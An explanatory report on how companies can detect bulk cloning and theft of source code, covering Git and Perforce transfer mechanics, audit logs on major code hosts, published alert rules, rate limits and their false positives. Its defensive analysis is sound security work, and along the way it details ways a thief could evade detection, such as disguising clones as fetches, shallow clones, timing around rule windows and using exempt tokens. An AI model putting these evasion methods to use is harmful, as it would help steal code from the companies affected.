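# Detecting bulk cloning and theft of source code repositories

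## How source code is stored, copied and stolen

Source code is the text that programmers write and that computers turn into running programs. Companies keep it in repositories, which hold source code files and the history of their changes. Repositories are kept on a code host, a server or service such as GitHub, GitLab or Perforce. Engineers need to read code to work on it, so the host gives a copy to any person or program that presents a valid credential and has permission to read, even if that person is a thief.

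Detecting theft from a code host therefore means distinguishing a thief's copying from everyone else's. The crudest form of theft is bulk cloning, the copying of many repositories in a short time with one account or credential. The recurring example here is a company's AI training code, the programs that prepare the data, run the training across many processors and test the result. The trained model is a very large file of numbers, usually stored elsewhere, and its theft is a different problem.

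### Repositories and commits

Git's *About Version Control* defines version control as a system that records changes to files over time so that people can recall earlier versions. Git is the most widely used version control system. It records history as a series of commits, and its introductory chapter likens each commit to a picture of all the files at one moment. If a file has not changed since the last commit, Git saves space by storing a link to the earlier copy.

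Each commit has a 40-character identifier that Git computes from the commit's contents. The commit also contains its author's name, a date, a short message and the identifier of the commit before it. A program can follow these identifiers from the newest commit back to the first, so a thief who requests the newest commit ordinarily gets the project's entire history, including abandoned designs, old settings and any password that somebody committed by mistake and later deleted. A branch is a movable name for the latest commit in one line of work, and a tag is a fixed name for one commit, such as a release.

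### What happens in a clone and in a fetch

Cloning a Git repository makes a first copy of it on another machine, by default with its whole history. Fetching requests only the changes that an existing copy lacks. Both follow the same steps.

1. The client (the Git program on the engineer's machine) connects and authenticates. Over SSH, an encrypted way of logging in to a remote machine, it starts a program called git-upload-pack on the server and names one repository. Over HTTPS it sends web requests to the same effect, often with an access token, a secret string that lets a program act for a user or application without a password.
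2. The server lists its branches and tags, each with the identifier of the commit it currently points to.
3. The client sends a "want" line for each commit it is asking for, and then a "have" line for each commit it already holds. In a clone there are no "have" lines, since the client holds nothing yet.
4. The server works out the difference, compresses it into what Git calls a packfile, and sends it.

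Git's protocol has no authentication of its own and, according to Git's manual, relies on the transport, such as SSH, to provide it. The host therefore attaches the credential owner's name to a download, though someone else may have used the credential. The author's name in a commit doesn't identify who copied the code either, because it records who wrote it.

The manual's sample fetch shows the negotiation in step 3. The client asks for three commits and lists 32 that it already has in "have" lines, and the server confirms that it has two of those before sending the packfile. In the sample clone, the client sends only "want" lines and an end marker. The server runs the same program for a clone and a fetch, and version 2 of the protocol uses the same command, "fetch", for both. To tell them apart, a host has to look at the "have" lines or at how much data it sent.

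The server also cannot verify the client's "have" lines. It can check that a commit exists in its own store, but not that the client holds it. A client that lies may miss data it needs, since the server leaves out whatever the client claims to have. But a client that claimed only the project's very first commit would receive nearly everything through a request that had the same form as an ordinary fetch, although the size of the transfer would be harder to disguise.

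Transfer size can also mislead, because Git can copy only part of a repository. Git's manual for the clone command describes several ways to do this. A shallow clone limits the history to a chosen number of commits, a single-branch clone omits other branches, and a partial clone can leave out file contents until Git needs them. Honest engineers use these options to save time and disk space. A shallow clone of depth one is also close to ideal for a thief, because it holds every current file on the chosen branch and generates perhaps a small fraction of the traffic of a full clone.

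Request counts can mislead. A client that is already up to date reads the list of branches and disconnects, so a program that checks for changes every few minutes can make hundreds of requests a day and copy nothing. A single clone command can also copy many repositories, because a repository can contain submodules, which are references to other repositories, and one option makes the command clone those too. An engineer setting up a new laptop may start a dozen clones in a minute this way. A thief who wants many unrelated repositories has to run the command in a loop, but the requests that reach the server can look much alike in both cases.

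### Central systems: Perforce

Every Git client mirrors the full repository. Perforce belongs to an older family of centralized systems, in which one server holds every revision of every file and client machines check files out of it. Perforce's *Fundamental parts of Helix Core Server* calls this shared store the depot. An engineer sets up a workspace, a folder on their own machine that mirrors part of the depot, and fills it with the sync command.

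Sync works on individual files. According to Perforce's *p4 sync* (2019), an engineer with read access can request one file, one folder, an old revision, or the state of the depot on a given date. If the workspace is new and the engineer names no files, the server sends every file that the workspace's settings make visible, which may be a large amount.

A Perforce server also keeps track of what each client has, whereas Git relies on the client to report it. Perforce's *Some of the Wonders of the Sync Command* (2014) explains that the server sends a file, waits in the background for an acknowledgement, and then adds the file to a "havelist" that it keeps for that workspace. The list is meant to let an interrupted sync resume where it stopped, but it also provides a file-by-file record of what each workspace has received, which Git does not have.

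Perforce's havelist doesn't prove what somebody copied. One sync option fills a workspace without updating the list. Perforce intends it for build environments where nobody needs to track the files afterwards, but a careful thief could use it to copy files without adding them to the list. Another option updates the list without sending any files, so an innocent engineer's havelist may include files that the sync never sent.

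On balance, the central design gives the defender finer detail and control, since an administrator can grant or refuse access to a single folder. Engineers can also do little in Perforce while disconnected from the server. But they still have the current files, and someone who wants to run the system elsewhere does not need its history.

### Other routes to the same code

Cloning is the route that gives bulk cloning its name, but the same files leave a code host in several other ways.

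The simplest way to copy a repository's files is to download an archive. On GitHub, anyone who can read a repository can click a button to save its files as a zip, without using Git. GitHub's *Downloading source code archives*, a guide to a company-run version of the product that GitHub discontinued in 2023, explains that an archive can hold any branch, tag or single commit, without the history, and that each archive has a predictable web address. A short script can therefore download archives from a list of addresses.

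The web view shows files in a browser, one page at a time. Copying a large system this way is slow, but someone who wants only the two hundred lines that contain its key idea can copy them quickly, or photograph the screen without downloading anything.

Code hosts also offer a programming interface through which software can request files and archives directly. Search tools and dashboards use it constantly. A fork is a new repository on the host, linked to the user's own account, that starts as a copy of the original. Creating a fork doesn't move any code out of the company. But if someone later clones the fork, the request contains the fork's name, so an alert that covers only the original won't detect it.

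Build machines compile and test software after each change, so they need access to the code. JetBrains' build server, TeamCity, automatically creates Perforce workspaces on its build machines, according to the company's *Perforce Workspace Handling in TeamCity*. Anyone who can log in to such a machine, or edit the instructions it runs, can read the code there without requesting it from the code host under their own account.

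The last route is through applications that the company has allowed to read its code, such as security scanners, project trackers and AI coding assistants. Each holds a token or similar credential, and one token may give access to many repositories. Keeping the token secret depends as much on the outside firm that stores it as on the company that issued it.

### Acquiring code and removing it

A code host can record that somebody acquired code, but not what happened to the copy afterwards. Acquiring code means copying it from the host to a machine, which engineers do every working day. Removing it means taking it out of the company's control, by copying it to a USB stick, uploading it to a personal account or leaving with the laptop. Only removal is clearly theft, and it happens without the host's involvement.

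Git widens the gap because an engineer who already has a copy of the code doesn't need to request it again. Most Git operations use only the local disk, which Git's introduction describes as a convenience for tasks such as browsing the history, comparing versions and committing new work on an aeroplane. Another advertised strength is that every clone is a full backup from which a company can restore a dead server. For the defender, however, each clone is also a complete copy that its holder can read, search and duplicate unnoticed.

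Of the signs of theft, timing is the one that local copies weaken most. Suppose an engineer clones a repository for legitimate work in the first week of a job, updates the copy every morning, and decides three years later to take it to a competitor. On the day of the theft, there may be no clone to detect. The host can only notice the engineer downloading code they don't already have, and how much of that there is depends on how widely they have read the company's code during their employment.

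### An imaginary company, and who might steal from it

The calculations here use an imaginary company with 2,000 engineers and 4,000 repositories. Its AI training system is spread over 60 of the repositories, or 1.5% of them. All of these numbers are invented. To steal that system, a thief needs enough code, configuration and build instructions to run or rebuild it elsewhere. That may require all 60 repositories or only the most important dozen.

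An employee who steals source code has permission to read it, knows which repositories matter, and probably has copies of several already. They can also spread the copying out. By copying one more repository each working day, they can collect 60 in twelve weeks. This is slow accumulation, which means gathering the parts of a system over weeks or months, at a rate that looks normal on any single day.

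An outsider with a stolen credential has permission to copy the repositories but may not know which 60 of the 4,000 to take, and the company may cancel the credential at any time. Both are reasons to copy everything within reach. An intruder who took 400 repositories at random would get, on average, only six of the 60. Real intruders can read repository names and search for likely words, so they should do better than chance, but they still have reason to copy in bulk because they don't know exactly what to take, and a large volume of copying is the easiest sign to detect.

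Automated programs that act for someone, such as build jobs, connected applications and AI agents that write code for an engineer, are harder to classify. They read at machine speed and at all hours, so an amount of copying that would be startling from a person may be routine for them. An outsider may also steal a program's token, or an employee may change its instructions, and in both cases the host records the program's name, not the thief's.

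### False positives and recall

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real thefts, or of theft-related events, that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events, or harmless people, that it flags.

Suppose a code host serves 1,000 downloads in a month, 10 of them part of a theft and 990 ordinary work. A detector flags 8 of the theft downloads and 99 of the ordinary ones, so its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. Only 8 of the 107 alerts the security team receives, about one in thirteen, concern the theft, even though both rates sound respectable.

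Recall depends on whether it is counted by download or by thief. If one person made all ten stolen downloads, a single flag might have been enough to catch that person, and recall is 100% by thief, compared with 80% by download. Any claim about a detector is hard to judge without knowing which its maker counted.

Because thefts are rare, even a low false positive rate would make nearly all of the imaginary company's alerts false. If a detector judges each of the 2,000 engineers once per working day and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 20 false alerts a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If there is one theft that year and the detector catches it, only one of the 5,001 alerts is real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% still leaves 500 false alerts a year.

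If false alerts fell on engineers at random, a daily rate of 1% would flag about 92% of innocent staff at least once in the year, and a rate of 0.1% would flag about 22%. In practice, the alerts would probably fall repeatedly on the engineers whose jobs involve working across much of the code.

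## The case for logging every clone, fetch and download

Changing source code leaves a commit in the repository, but reading it leaves no trace there. A company that wants to know who copied its AI training code therefore depends on repository telemetry, the code host's records of who read, copied or changed which repository, when and with what credential. People who want to log every read argue that without a record, nobody can judge whether a read was normal, an investigator can't work out how much a thief took, and a lawyer will struggle to show a court that the defendant ever had the files.

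Companies that sell code hosting make the same argument. GitHub's *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs* urges enterprise customers to keep long-term copies of their logs so they can analyze them and respond quickly to security incidents. In *Audit log for Git operations (clone, pull, push)*, a request in Atlassian's issue tracker for its code host Bitbucket, a customer asks for a record of Git activity to monitor installed apps and the use of SSH and API keys.

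Logs that a company starts keeping after a theft also won't show the theft. GitHub can stream events to a customer's own storage, but only events that occur after the customer turns streaming on. Atlassian's longer Bitbucket log likewise starts only on the day an administrator links the customer's workspace to it. Supporters of logging therefore compare it to insurance, because a company has to set it up before it knows whether it will need it.

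### What GitHub records

GitHub's audit log, its record of security-relevant events, includes reads. *Événements du journal d’audit pour votre entreprise*, GitHub's reference list of events for enterprise customers, has three for Git traffic: git.clone, git.fetch and git.push (commits sent to the host). All three have the same 26 fields, which cover the time, the account, the repository, the token, the client program and the type of connection.

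GitHub leaves Git events, such as clones and fetches, out of the audit log's web view because there are so many of them. An administrator who checks only that view might wrongly conclude that nobody has cloned anything. Customers can get Git events through the REST API (a programming interface that works by web requests), exported files, or the audit log stream. GitHub keeps these events for only seven days, compared with up to six months for most others.

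When someone downloads a source archive as a zip file, GitHub logs a repo.download_zip event instead of git.clone. An investigator who searches only for clone events will miss these downloads.

Requests through GitHub's APIs can appear as api.request events, which include the address requested, the method and the status code of the reply. An enterprise owner has to turn these events on, and they arrive only through the audit log stream. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, the stream includes only requests to "security relevant endpoints", so a script that reads files one at a time through an API might not leave a record. The safest way for a company to find out is to run such a script and check the stream for its requests.

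Exported Git events also omit anything a user initiates in the web browser or through the REST or GraphQL APIs, according to GitHub. In its example, a user merges a change in the browser and GitHub pushes it to the main branch, but the export contains no push event. So an export with no suspicious Git events doesn't rule out copying through the browser or these APIs.

GitHub also hides the source IP address of each request unless the customer chooses to display it. A company investigating a suspected stolen credential will want that address early, so it makes sense to turn the setting on beforehand. GitHub warns that the customer must then meet any legal obligations that come with viewing or storing the addresses.

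### Keeping the records for longer than a week

Because of the seven-day limit, a company that wants a longer record of reads has to copy the events elsewhere. GitHub can stream them to cloud storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or to log-analysis products such as Splunk and Datadog, where the company can keep them for as long as it likes.

If the company pauses the stream, GitHub holds the events for seven days and sends them when the stream resumes. After a longer pause, the stream restarts from a week before the time it resumes, and earlier events are lost. After three weeks or more, GitHub keeps nothing from the pause. Datadog accepts only events from the previous 18 hours, so a Datadog customer can lose records over a long weekend. GitHub checks each stream once a day and emails the enterprise's owners if it finds a faulty configuration, which they must fix within six days to avoid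 losing events.

An intruder with an owner's privileges could pause the stream, but GitHub records changes to a stream, including pauses, as audit events. These are not Git events, so they should stay in the ordinary log for months. Duplicates are a smaller problem. GitHub guarantees to deliver each event at least once, so it sometimes delivers one twice, and anyone counting clones needs to remove the repeats first.

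On GitHub Enterprise Server, which a company runs on its own machines, an administrator must switch Git events on. According to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*, the option appears only if the company has set a limited retention period for the whole audit log, after which the server permanently deletes old data. A company that keeps its audit log forever would therefore have to set a limit before it could record clones. GitHub also advises customers to monitor their storage after switching Git events on, and leaves these events out of the log's search results.

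### One clone record, field by field

Suppose the imaginary company from the previous section uses GitHub, and an investigator finds the record below. The field names are GitHub's and the values are invented. The table leaves out a few internal identifiers and shows the time in a readable format.

| Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| @timestamp | 11 March 2026, 23:42:10 UTC | When the clone took place |
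| action | git.clone | A first copy, not an update |
| actor, actor_id | hpetrov, 48213 | The account that the credential belongs to |
| business, org | example-co, example-training | The company, and the group of repositories within it |
| repository, repository_id | example-training/job-scheduler, 90417 | The repository copied |
| repository_public | false | The code was private |
| transport_protocol_name | http | The client used web requests, not SSH |
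| programmatic_access_type | personal access token | The kind of credential |
| token_id, hashed_token | 7719032, a long string | Which token, without revealing the token itself |
| token_scopes | repo | What the token permits |
| user_agent | git/2.51.0 | The client program, as the client describes itself |

The investigator learns that somebody used one of Petrov's tokens late on a Wednesday evening (UTC) to copy the program that schedules training jobs. The token fields are probably the most useful. A hash is a scrambled form of a secret that can't be reversed in practice, but anyone who has the secret can compute it again. If the company later finds a token in a leaked file, it can compute the hash and search for every use of that token. The scope shows how much else was at risk, since a token with "repo" scope can read every private repository that Petrov can read. The client's description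 of itself is weaker evidence because a thief can change it.

If Petrov says he was asleep, the record can't show whether he is telling the truth. The investigator would need the IP address, the company's network logs or Petrov's laptop to go further.

GitHub's clone record also has no field for the size of the transfer, the branch, or whether the client asked for the full history, so a shallow clone of the current files and a full copy of ten years' work would produce the same record. The logs may not reliably distinguish a clone from a fetch either, since a client can disguise a full copy as a fetch. An investigator should therefore treat git.fetch events as possible copies too, particularly when an account fetches from a repository it has never cloned.

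### What the other hosts record

GitLab's record fills one of these gaps with a field called written_bytes, the number of bytes the server sent to the client, according to GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples*. A full copy disguised as a fetch would therefore stand out by its size. GitLab creates these records when signed-in users read over SSH or HTTPS, or press the download button in the browser.

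GitLab doesn't store the records, though. GitLab's *[Streaming Audit Event] Git fetch actions*, the original proposal, explains that Git operations are so frequent that storing them as normal audit events would generate too much data. GitLab instead sends the records to a destination the customer sets up, and customers who haven't set one up don't get them. GitLab's *Add git audit streaming events* lists a licence for Ultimate, the top paid tier, as a precondition.

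Bitbucket Cloud, which Atlassian hosts, has much weaker logging. Maupin (2021) asked for a record of clones in *View access logs*, a thread on Atlassian's forum, and an Atlassian employee replied that the audit log did not include clone, pull or push events. Atlassian later announced that it planned to add Git activity such as clones, but its *Bitbucket Cloud audit log events* doesn't list them, even though it includes events that Atlassian is still working towards. Customers can still ask Atlassian's support staff for clone, push and pull logs after a security incident, going back at most 30 days, according to Atlassian's *Request audit log data for a workspace*. Atlassian requires legal action or a subpoena for anything older.

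The self-hosted edition of Bitbucket records more. According to Atlassian's *Audit log events in Bitbucket*, version 7.7 logs archive downloads at the Advanced auditing level, and clones and pulls if an administrator selects the higher Full level.

Microsoft's Azure DevOps appears not to record reads of code. Microsoft's *Auditing events list* has ten actions for Git repositories, such as creating, renaming, forking and deleting them, but none is a clone, fetch or download. However, Microsoft's *Auditing for Azure DevOps is now in Public Preview* (2019) gave "code downloads" as an example of an event that the new log would record, so either Microsoft dropped the event or the list is incomplete. A customer can check by querying Azure DevOps for the events that its organization's log can contain. Auditing is off by default and isn't available on self-hosted servers, according to Microsoft's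 *Access, export, and filter audit logs*.

Perforce offers the finest detail. Perforce's *Auditing user file access* describes a log with one line for each file a user reads, giving the time, user, workspace, IP address, command, file and revision. The log should also cover the sync option that copies files without adding them to the havelist, because it grows whenever any user gets file content. Perforce's *Using structured logging* lists another record type that includes each file's size. But the audit log is off by default and grows very quickly once turned on. Companies with many engineers often add replicas, extra servers that share the load, and each replica that serves files needs its own log. If an administrator forgets to set one up, file reads through that replica are not recorded.

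Gerrit is a free code host built around code review. Its server logs each Git command sent over SSH, along with the account and repository, and can log web requests separately.

| Code host | Are reads logged? | Granularity | How long | Paid tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Enterprise Cloud | Yes | One record per clone or fetch | 7 days, or as long as the customer keeps a streamed copy | Enterprise |
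| GitLab | Yes, but only to a stream | One record per operation, with bytes sent | As long as the customer keeps it | Ultimate |
| Bitbucket Cloud | Not in the audit log; support staff can supply logs after an incident | Clones, pushes and pulls | 30 days | Atlassian Guard, a paid add-on, keeps other events for up to 180 days |
| Bitbucket, self-hosted | Yes, at the Full level | One record per clone or pull | The administrator decides | Data Center |
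| Azure DevOps | None listed | Changes to repositories only | 90 days for the events it does log | No tier adds reads; auditing requires Microsoft Entra ID, an identity service |
| Gerrit | Yes, in the server's own logs | One line per Git command | The administrator decides | None; the software is free |
| Perforce | Yes, if an administrator turns it on | One line per file | The administrator decides | No separate tier |

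A company that chooses a code host partly for security would do well to check the second column first. An Azure DevOps customer can't get a record of clones by streaming the log, because the log apparently doesn't include them. It would have to collect evidence elsewhere, for example from laptops or the network.

### Automated builds and shared accounts

When GitHub first offered streaming, it told customers in *Audit log streaming is now in public beta* that most of the events any enterprise generates would be Git events. Machines produce much of that traffic. Suppose each of the imaginary company's 2,000 engineers fetches ten times a day and pushes five times. The engineers make 20,000 reads a day. If each of their 10,000 pushes starts a build with eight jobs, each on a separate machine, the builds make 80,000 reads, so four out of five reads are automated.

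Builds account for an even larger share of clones. A build machine often starts empty and deletes its files afterwards, so it clones where an engineer would fetch. If each engineer clones one new repository a week, people make about 400 clones a day and builds make 80,000, so roughly one clone in 200 comes from a person. These numbers are invented, but a company's raw clone count probably reflects mainly the activity of its build system.

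Filtering out the builds also hides any thief who works through the build system. If every build uses one account called build-bot, a thief who clones all 60 training repositories through it adds 60 records to that day's 80,000, all under the same name. GitHub's Git events don't help much here because they lack the actor_is_bot field found in most of its other events.

GitLab's engineers ran into a related problem. They built a feature to log whether a user had cloned, fetched or pushed, and tried to release it to everyone in version 18.3. GitLab's *Source Code*, the plan for repairing the feature, explains that the part of GitLab that received the events recognised only user names. Build machines and production servers often sign in with a deploy token, a credential that belongs to a project rather than a person, so their events caused a flood of errors. The team withdrew the feature, enabled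 it for human users in 18.10, and extended it to the rest in 19.0. GitLab's *Cloning private repo with deploy token fails (audit_event_streaming_git_operations flag enabled)* reports that an earlier attempt at logging stopped deploy tokens from cloning private projects until GitLab turned the logging off.

Companies can do a good deal to identify the person behind an automated read. The simplest step is to give each build or application its own credential, so that the token or key identifies one purpose. GitLab logs the number of the SSH key that a client used, which distinguishes keys with similar names. The company can then match the time of a read against the build system's log to find out which build ran and whose change started it. GitLab has also begun to record both names when a service account acts for a user under what it calls a composite identity. This helps with AI agents that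 work on an engineer's behalf, but a nightly build that nobody in particular started still has no person to record.

### What use is a log that nobody reads?

Nobody at the imaginary company will read 100,000 records a day, and critics of logging are right that a log nobody reads doesn't detect anything. A company could stream every event GitHub offers and still first learn of a theft when its code appeared on a public website. Alert rules can check some of the records automatically, but they don't come with the log.

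The usual reply is that the log is still useful after the company discovers the theft some other way. It lets the company list the repositories that the thief copied with the stolen credential, replace the passwords stored in them, and find out whether the training system was among them. Without the list, the company has to assume that the thief took everything the credential could reach. For an account with wide access, that could mean treating 4,000 repositories as stolen when the thief had copied 400. Atlassian's support procedure for Bitbucket Cloud allows only this use, since customers can't request clone logs until they have had an incident.

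This reply is sound only if the company still has the records when it discovers the copying. The employee who copies one training repository each working day for twelve weeks makes 60 clones. If the company finds out on the last day, a seven-day log contains five of them and a 30-day log contains about 22. If it finds out five weeks later, neither log contains any, but a 180-day log still contains all 60.

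A single company would save little money by keeping fewer records. If each record takes up a kilobyte, 100,000 reads a day come to about 25 gigabytes in a working year, which would fit on a phone. Privacy law is a better reason to keep fewer. Atlassian explains its 30-day limit by citing the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and says firms should not keep personal data for longer than necessary. A company that wants to keep a year of records on what its engineers read would have to argue that thefts take that long to be discovered.

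## The case for alert thresholds and download limits

The simplest way to find bulk cloning in a code host's records is to count how many different repositories one account or access token has cloned in the last few minutes or hours. A program does this and raises an alert if the count reaches a set threshold.

Supporters of thresholds point out that they are easy to build. The detector can be a ten-line query, and it works from the first day because it needs no history of what each engineer usually reads. Its alerts are also easy to explain. An analyst can tell an engineer that their token copied 40 repositories in five minutes, and the engineer can say whether that was them.

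Thresholds also work well against some thieves who use stolen credentials. A post on Google's security forum describes a group of attackers that its author had learned about at a previous employer. They took over a developer's account, created a personal access token (which acts for a single user), and cloned every repository the account could read, using VPN services to hide their location. Cloning on that scale produces a high clone count within minutes, whoever the account belongs to.

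### Published rules for GitHub

Companies that sell log-analysis software publish threshold rules for GitHub's audit log. Elastic's *GitHub Exfiltration via High Number of Repository Clones by User* (2025) counts every clone a user makes, while Elastic's *High Number of Cloned GitHub Repos From PAT* counts private repositories cloned with one personal access token (PAT). Datadog's *GitHub personal access token granted and used to clone large amount of repositories* also counts clones made with a token. Google's rule links a newly created token to cloning soon afterwards.

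| Rule | What it counts | Alert at | Window | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, by user | All clones, including repeats | 25 | 9 minutes | Medium |
| Elastic, by token | Different private repositories | 10, in the text of December 2024 | 6 minutes | Low |
| Datadog, by token | Different repositories | 5 and 10 | Not published | Medium and high, or one level lower |
| Google, new token | Different non-public repositories | 6 | 30 minutes | High |

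The description of Datadog's rule gives medium severity at five repositories and high at ten. It is probably out of date, because according to the changelog, Datadog lowered high to medium and medium to low in January 2025. Since August 2025 the rule has counted distinct repositories, so repeated clones of the same one no longer raise the count. The lack of a stated time window matters more than the uncertain severity levels, because cloning five repositories in a minute is very different from cloning five in a day.

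Elastic's user rule, updated in April 2026, counts repeated clones of the same repository, so a user who clones one repository 25 times in nine minutes triggers an alert, even if the repository is public. The rule runs every eight minutes, so a burst of clones can be split between two checks. If a thief makes 40 clones at an even pace over twelve minutes, one check may count 20 and the next 23, and neither raises an alert.

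The token rule is stricter about what it counts, but it covers only two kinds of token: OAuth tokens, which applications receive when a user authorises them, and fine-grained personal tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories. As written, the query leaves out GitHub's older "classic" tokens and SSH keys. The threshold of ten comes from Elastic's 2024 text. The listing for the current version, 210, doesn't give a threshold, so customers should check their installed copy.

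A low-severity alert may wait a long time before anyone opens it. Elastic's *GitHub UEBA* (2023) addresses this by raising a medium-severity alert when one account triggers several GitHub alerts within an hour. UEBA (user and entity behavior analytics) tools look for unusual behaviour by people and machines.

Google's rule follows the attackers' method most closely. It triggers when a user gives a fine-grained token access to the company's code and then clones more than five different non-public repositories within 30 minutes. The rule matches the two events by user, not by token, so an engineer who creates a token and then clones six such repositories with an SSH key would also trigger it. It would miss a thief who uses a stolen existing token, because the log would show no new token.

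Datadog has two other rules without published thresholds. *GitHub mass exfiltration via cloning of repositories using a personal access token* covers classic and fine-grained tokens, raises the severity as the number of repositories grows, and checks whether the requests came from suspicious IP addresses. *GitHub anomalous number of repositories cloned by user* tests for unusual spikes in cloning instead of using a fixed number.

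Most of these rules examine only clone events and so miss archive downloads, for which Google lists another rule.

None of the rules comes with a measured recall or false positive rate. Elastic labels its token rule "Noise: Medium". Google's rule raised an alert when its author tested it by creating a token and cloning six private repositories. This confirms the rule works as written, but a company still has to find out how often its own engineers will trigger it.

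### Limits that stop the copying

An alert reports copying that has already happened. If a script clones one repository every two seconds, it can copy the imaginary company's 60 training repositories in two minutes and all 4,000 repositories in a little over two hours. Elastic's user rule may not run until eight minutes after the script starts, and then somebody has to read the alert. A hard limit cuts off the account as soon as it goes over the permitted number, even when nobody is on duty.

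GitLab sells a limit of this kind in its Ultimate tier. According to GitLab's *Git abuse rate limit (administration)*, an administrator sets a limit of up to 10,000 different repositories over a period of up to ten days. GitLab can then ban any user who downloads, clones or forks more than that within the period. A banned user can't sign in or reach any non-public group of projects until an administrator lifts the ban.

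The administrator can also leave automatic bans off and have GitLab send emails when somebody exceeds the limit. GitLab suggests starting this way to find the right limit. GitLab's *Git abuse rate limit* describes a version for a single group that also counts pulls and fetches. This helps against a thief who disguises a full copy as a fetch, but it also counts routine updates by engineers who update many existing copies every morning.

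Suppose the imaginary company sets the limit at 30 repositories in ten days. An intruder who clones at random gets 30 of the 4,000, and on average fewer than one of those belongs to the training system. An employee who knows what to take gets half of the system before the ban. If the twelve most important repositories are enough to rebuild the system, that employee never reaches the limit. An alert at ten repositories could still catch them if they copied all twelve at once.

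Mistaken bans also do more damage than mistaken alerts. An engineer whom GitLab bans by mistake can't work until an administrator responds, and any build that uses the engineer's personal token stops too. A company therefore has good reason to set the ban limit well above the alert threshold.

### Limits that protect the server

GitHub, Bitbucket and Gerrit don't appear to offer an equivalent limit on how many different repositories a user can download. Their published limits mostly cap the number of requests, to stop heavy traffic from slowing the server. A server can handle a great deal of copying without slowing down, so most of these limits are far too high to stop a theft.

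GitLab has similar limits. According to its *Git operations rate limits*, a user can by default run each command on each project up to 600 times a minute over SSH. A newer limit, still in beta, allows a user 6,000 operations a minute across all repositories. A thief could request every repository at the imaginary company in under a minute without exceeding either limit.

Bitbucket Cloud allows each user 60,000 Git requests and 1,500 archive downloads an hour, according to Atlassian's *API request limits*. At the archive limit, one user could download all 4,000 repositories in under three hours. Self-hosted Bitbucket's rate limit applies to Git over HTTP but not over SSH, according to Atlassian's *Improving instance stability with rate limiting*.

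GitHub's *Repository limits* recommends at most 15 reads a second for each repository, which would not stop a thief who reads each one once. On GitHub Enterprise Server, an administrator can limit Git operations per user, but the limit adapts to processor load, and GitHub's *Configuring rate limits* advises leaving it off unless GitHub's staff recommend it. GitHub also tightened its limits on anonymous downloads in 2025 (*Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests*, 2025), but those limits apply only to public code.

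Gerrit's quota plugin comes closest to a limit that would slow a thief. An administrator sets a rate of fetch requests for each group of users, and Gerrit applies it to each account. In an example from Gerrit's *Configuration*, a registered user can make 30 requests an hour and save up to 60 unused requests to make in a burst. If each clone takes one request, a thief with a full allowance could copy the 60 training repositories at once, but would need about five and a half days to copy all 4,000. The same limit would block a harmless program that checks one repository for changes every minute, because it counts requests even when they copy nothing.

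### Who sets off false alarms

Datadog warns that cloning is likely to spike when new staff join. Google gives a similar example, in which an engineer with a new laptop creates a new token and clones the repositories they work on. The rule uses this same pattern to detect theft.

Suppose 300 engineers join the imaginary company each year, another 500 get new laptops, and each of them clones a dozen private repositories within six minutes. An alert threshold of ten repositories would produce 800 false alerts a year, or about three every working day. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take 200 hours a year.

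Raising the threshold to 25 repositories would remove most of these alerts. If one engineer in ten clones that many when setting up a laptop, 80 alerts would remain. But the company would no longer get an alert when somebody copies only the dozen most important training repositories.

Automated systems cause more false alerts than people do. If the company's builds make 80,000 clones a day through one account, that account averages about 500 clones every nine minutes, which is 20 times the threshold of 25 in Elastic's user rule. The rule runs 180 times a day and could raise an alert about the build account every time. Counting only different repositories would lower the count, but probably not below the threshold at busy times.

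A security scanner that checks every repository for leaked passwords may clone all 4,000 each night, and backups can look the same. During a migration to another code host, somebody has to copy everything within a few days, and an analyst looking only at the count couldn't tell that from the theft of every repository.

### What exemptions cost

Elastic suggests exempting the IP addresses or tokens of known build systems from its token rule, and keeping a list of developers who often clone many repositories. It also suggests raising thresholds or excluding particular tokens during a migration. These steps make the alerts manageable, but the rule will miss a thief who uses an exempt account.

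The scanner's token, for example, can read every repository, so it is one of the most valuable credentials a thief could steal. If the company exempts it, no number of clones will raise an alert. A safer exemption would apply only when the token is used from the scanner's usual IP address, so a thief would have to work from the scanner's own machine to avoid an alert.

Exempting an address without checking the token is riskier. Elastic's guide to its user rule describes a typical theft in which a script running on a build machine or a rented cloud machine uses a stolen token. If the company exempts all its build machines by address, it won't detect a theft run from one of them.

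Exempting a list of frequent cloners carries a different risk, because those employees know the most about the company's code. A migration exemption is brief, but staff usually know the dates in advance, so an employee who plans to take code can wait for them.

GitLab lets an administrator exempt up to 100 users from its ban, but other exemptions are built in. The instance-wide limit never applies to administrators, deploy tokens or deploy keys, and the group version exempts the owners of the top-level group. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account therefore faces no limit, even though that account may have the widest access in the company.

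Datadog's mass-exfiltration rule used to exempt every account that GitHub marks as a bot. Datadog removed the filter in September 2025 because GitHub doesn't fill in the relevant field consistently.

Google's author tried adding a condition instead of an exemption, so that the rule raises an alert only if the request comes from an address that Spur, which tracks VPNs, lists as belonging to a VPN service. This should remove most new-laptop alerts if the company's own engineers don't use such services, but the rule misses any thief who connects from a rented server or the victim's own computer.

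A higher threshold for machines is often better than no threshold. Gerrit's sample settings give build servers a separate limit of ten fetch requests a minute, with bursts of up to 500. A company could similarly raise an alert if its scanner copies more than one full set of repositories in a night.

### The monorepo objection

Critics of thresholds point out that counting repositories is useless at a company with a monorepo, one repository that holds most or all of its code. A single clone copies everything without triggering any fixed threshold in the table above. Even GitLab's ban, at its lowest setting of one repository, would allow that clone.

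One response is to set the threshold in bytes. GitHub recommends keeping a repository below 10 gigabytes on disk. If a monorepo is that size and an engineer's morning fetch transfers a few megabytes, an alert at one gigabyte would easily distinguish a full copy from an update. GitLab's streamed records include the size of each transfer, but a GitHub customer would have to measure the traffic elsewhere. An engineer cloning the repository onto a new laptop would still trigger an alert, and a shallow clone might stay below the threshold.

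Counting the folders and files that somebody reads works better where the logs record them. Perforce logs each file, so a company could raise an alert when someone outside the training team copies the training folders. This method doesn't work for an ordinary clone on GitHub.

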